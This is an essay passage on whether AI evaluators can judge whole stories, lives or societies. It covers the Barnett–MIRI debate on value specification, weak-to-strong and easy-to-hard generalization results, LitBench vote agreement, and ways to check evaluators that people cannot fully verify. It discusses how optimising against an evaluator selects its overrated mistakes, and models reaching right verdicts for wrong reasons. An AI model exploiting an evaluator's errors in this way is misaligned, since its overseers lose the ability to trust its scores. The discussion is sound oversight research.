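Raters might need less help if the model they are training already has a good idea of what people value. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 was evidence for something like this. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long warned that human values are complex and hard to specify. Yet GPT-4 followed people's directions and stayed within moral constraints fairly well, and it usually judged the ordinary outcomes people described to it much as a sensible person would. Barnett concluded that developers already had something close to a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, and that specifying values looked easier than MIRI had suggested. He stressed that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking that AIs wouldn't understand human values, and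 he didn't claim that an AI that judges outcomes well will act on its judgments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that this missed his point. He said he had always expected a capable AI to be able to predict human judgments, and that the difficulty was making it want what people value. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, replied that the hard part was finding concepts that remain good targets when a powerful system optimises for them, and had never been common sense about everyday situations.

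Yudkowsky's distinction matters less for an evaluator, which only has to give verdicts, but a similar one applies. If asked plainly, a language model may answer that sixty wonderful years are better than thirty. It may also be able to predict that people who read about Jen will rate the two lives the same. If a developer trains it to predict ratings, the training rewards it for outputting that prediction instead of its own answer.

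Soares's objection applies directly to evaluators, because developers use them to pick the highest-scoring item from a very large set. An evaluator whose scores match people's judgments on nearly all ordinary plans could still, through one of its rare mistakes, give a bad plan its highest score. The evidence from GPT-4 also concerns outcomes that people can judge for themselves, so it supports an evaluator's rating of a whole society only to the extent that judging a society resembles judging an ordinary event.

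### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model can learn more from flawed labels than the labels contain. Their paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human raters. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct answers. The measure of success was

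share of gap recovered = (student - teacher) / (ceiling - teacher)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students consistently did better than their teachers. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks once the researchers changed the training to let it keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with those labels. But the results were much worse on the task most like the one here, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, where students with ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap.

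A strong model can outdo its teacher when the correct answer is easier for it to learn than the teacher's mistakes. Human shortcuts may be easy to learn, since the books and reviews that language models are trained on are full of them. Burns and colleagues warned that their experiment differs from the real problem in this respect, because human errors may be easier for a future model to imitate than GPT-2's were for GPT-4. If all the raters give endings too much weight, training on more of their ratings will only reinforce that error.

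Later experiments have given the teacher different limits. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained evaluators on easier maths problems and then used them, with some success, to choose among answers to harder ones. The equivalent here would be to train an evaluator on lives, worlds and trajectories short or small enough for people to judge carefully, and then apply it to longer or larger ones. This would avoid teaching it the mistakes people make when a task overwhelms them. But the harder maths problems also had known answers, so the researchers could check whether the evaluators' training carried over.

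### Votes on whole stories

Short stories are small enough for readers to judge as wholes. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to prompts and readers vote for the stories they like. The stories in the test set averaged 550 words. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with clearly more votes as the better. They kept only pairs in which the winner had been posted later, so it hadn't won by being visible for longer. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones.

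| Evaluator | Agreement with readers' votes |
|---|---|
| Best untrained judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 73% |
| Evaluator trained on 43,827 pairs | 78% |
| Trained evaluator that writes out its reasoning first | 72% |
| Sum of separately identified features | 61.2% |

An untrained judge therefore scores only five percentage points below one trained on votes, which supports Barnett's point. Those five points may reflect the tastes of one forum, whose users like twists and clever punchlines, rather than a better understanding of stories.

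In the last row, the features fall well short of the trained evaluator, but this is weak evidence that stories are organic unities. The researchers used a small, simple model to find out what the votes reflect, not to build the best possible sum. Some of its features, such as shifts in tone, also describe how parts of a story relate to each other.

Evaluators were less accurate when they explained themselves first, perhaps because readers respond to something about the whole that a list of reasons misses. But the reasoning used in training came from GPT-4.1 and may simply have been poor. Fein and colleagues also found that larger evaluators of this kind did somewhat better, reaching 74%.

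They also tested the trained evaluator on stories from outside the forum. AI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers compared the stories that the evaluator scored highest and lowest for each prompt. The crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. They may have had different tastes from Reddit users, or the 64 stories may have been very similar. But the result is also what we would expect if Soares's objection is right, because picking the top score out of 64 favours stories that the evaluator overrates. A developer who searched millions of life plans would be selecting much more strongly.

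### Right verdicts for other reasons

An evaluator can agree with people's verdicts without noticing what they noticed. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with experts' written explanations of why they preferred one AI response to another. GPT-5 split each explanation into points, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven points. Nineteen models then judged the same pairs and listed their five main reasons for each pair. Another model counted how many of the experts' points each list contained.

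In one case, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts objected that response A left out the name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred response B, but because B used emojis and was labelled "Under 100 Characters". o3-mini matched none of the experts' four points, while the larger o3 matched three. Across the whole test, the two models chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini gave about half as many of the experts' reasons.

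Even the best models recovered only about 40% of them. That is better than it sounds, because a model that gives five reasons can't match all seven of an expert's, and experts leave things out too. More importantly, the measure can't distinguish an evaluator whose reasons are worse than people's from one whose reasons are better. An evaluator that spotted a link between chapter 2 and chapter 30 would get no credit if the experts had missed it. We can tell that o3-mini's reasons about the advertisements were worse only because anyone can check them by counting to 100.

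Wang and colleagues also trained an evaluator to reach the right verdict for the same reasons as the experts. They multiplied the reward for its verdict (1 if correct, 0 if not) by a score for its reasons, so a correct verdict with none of the experts' reasons earned nothing. This raised the match with the experts from 25%, for an evaluator trained on verdicts alone, to 37%, and improved accuracy on other tests. For judging wholes, though, the method has the same weakness as a rubric, because it turns each explanation into independent points and drops general impressions. A reason such as "the ending changes what the beginning meant" would survive only if the expert had named the passages.

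### Checking a verdict that no person can reach

Suppose an evaluator prefers one of two plans for a society, and both are too long for anyone to read. A developer could first test the evaluator on smaller plans that a panel of experts can judge properly in a month. She would train it on verdicts that ordinary raters reach in an hour, then check whether it agrees with the panel more than the raters do. If it does, that would show it can go beyond its raters. She would still have to assume that it also does so on plans too large for the panel to judge, and that the panel's month of work removed the raters' shortcuts rather than making them more elaborate.

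She could also change a single link, for example by having someone else pay the grocer's bill in the novel about the widow and leaving the rest alone. If the evaluator's score doesn't move, it has probably missed the link. If the score falls, but doesn't fall after an equally small change that breaks no link, the evaluator is taking the link into account. This test requires someone to know about the link beforehand, and it doesn't show how far the score should fall.

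A more promising approach is to have the evaluator cite the passages behind its verdict. A person who would never find the connection between chapters 2 and 30 of a very long book can judge it easily with both passages in front of her. A second evaluator can supply passages that count against the first one's reading, as Ought's second expert did. This works for links between a few parts, but not for resentment that builds up through a thousand slight details, because ten of them may look trivial and the worst ten may look like cruelty.

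People will eventually be able to check some of the evaluator's predictions. If it predicted that the first society would be richer and less violent, people living there could find out in thirty years whether it was right. But two evaluators could make all the same predictions, pass all the same tests on smaller cases, and still disagree about whether the extra wealth was worth the loss of an older way of life. Later events wouldn't show which of them had weighed that loss correctly.
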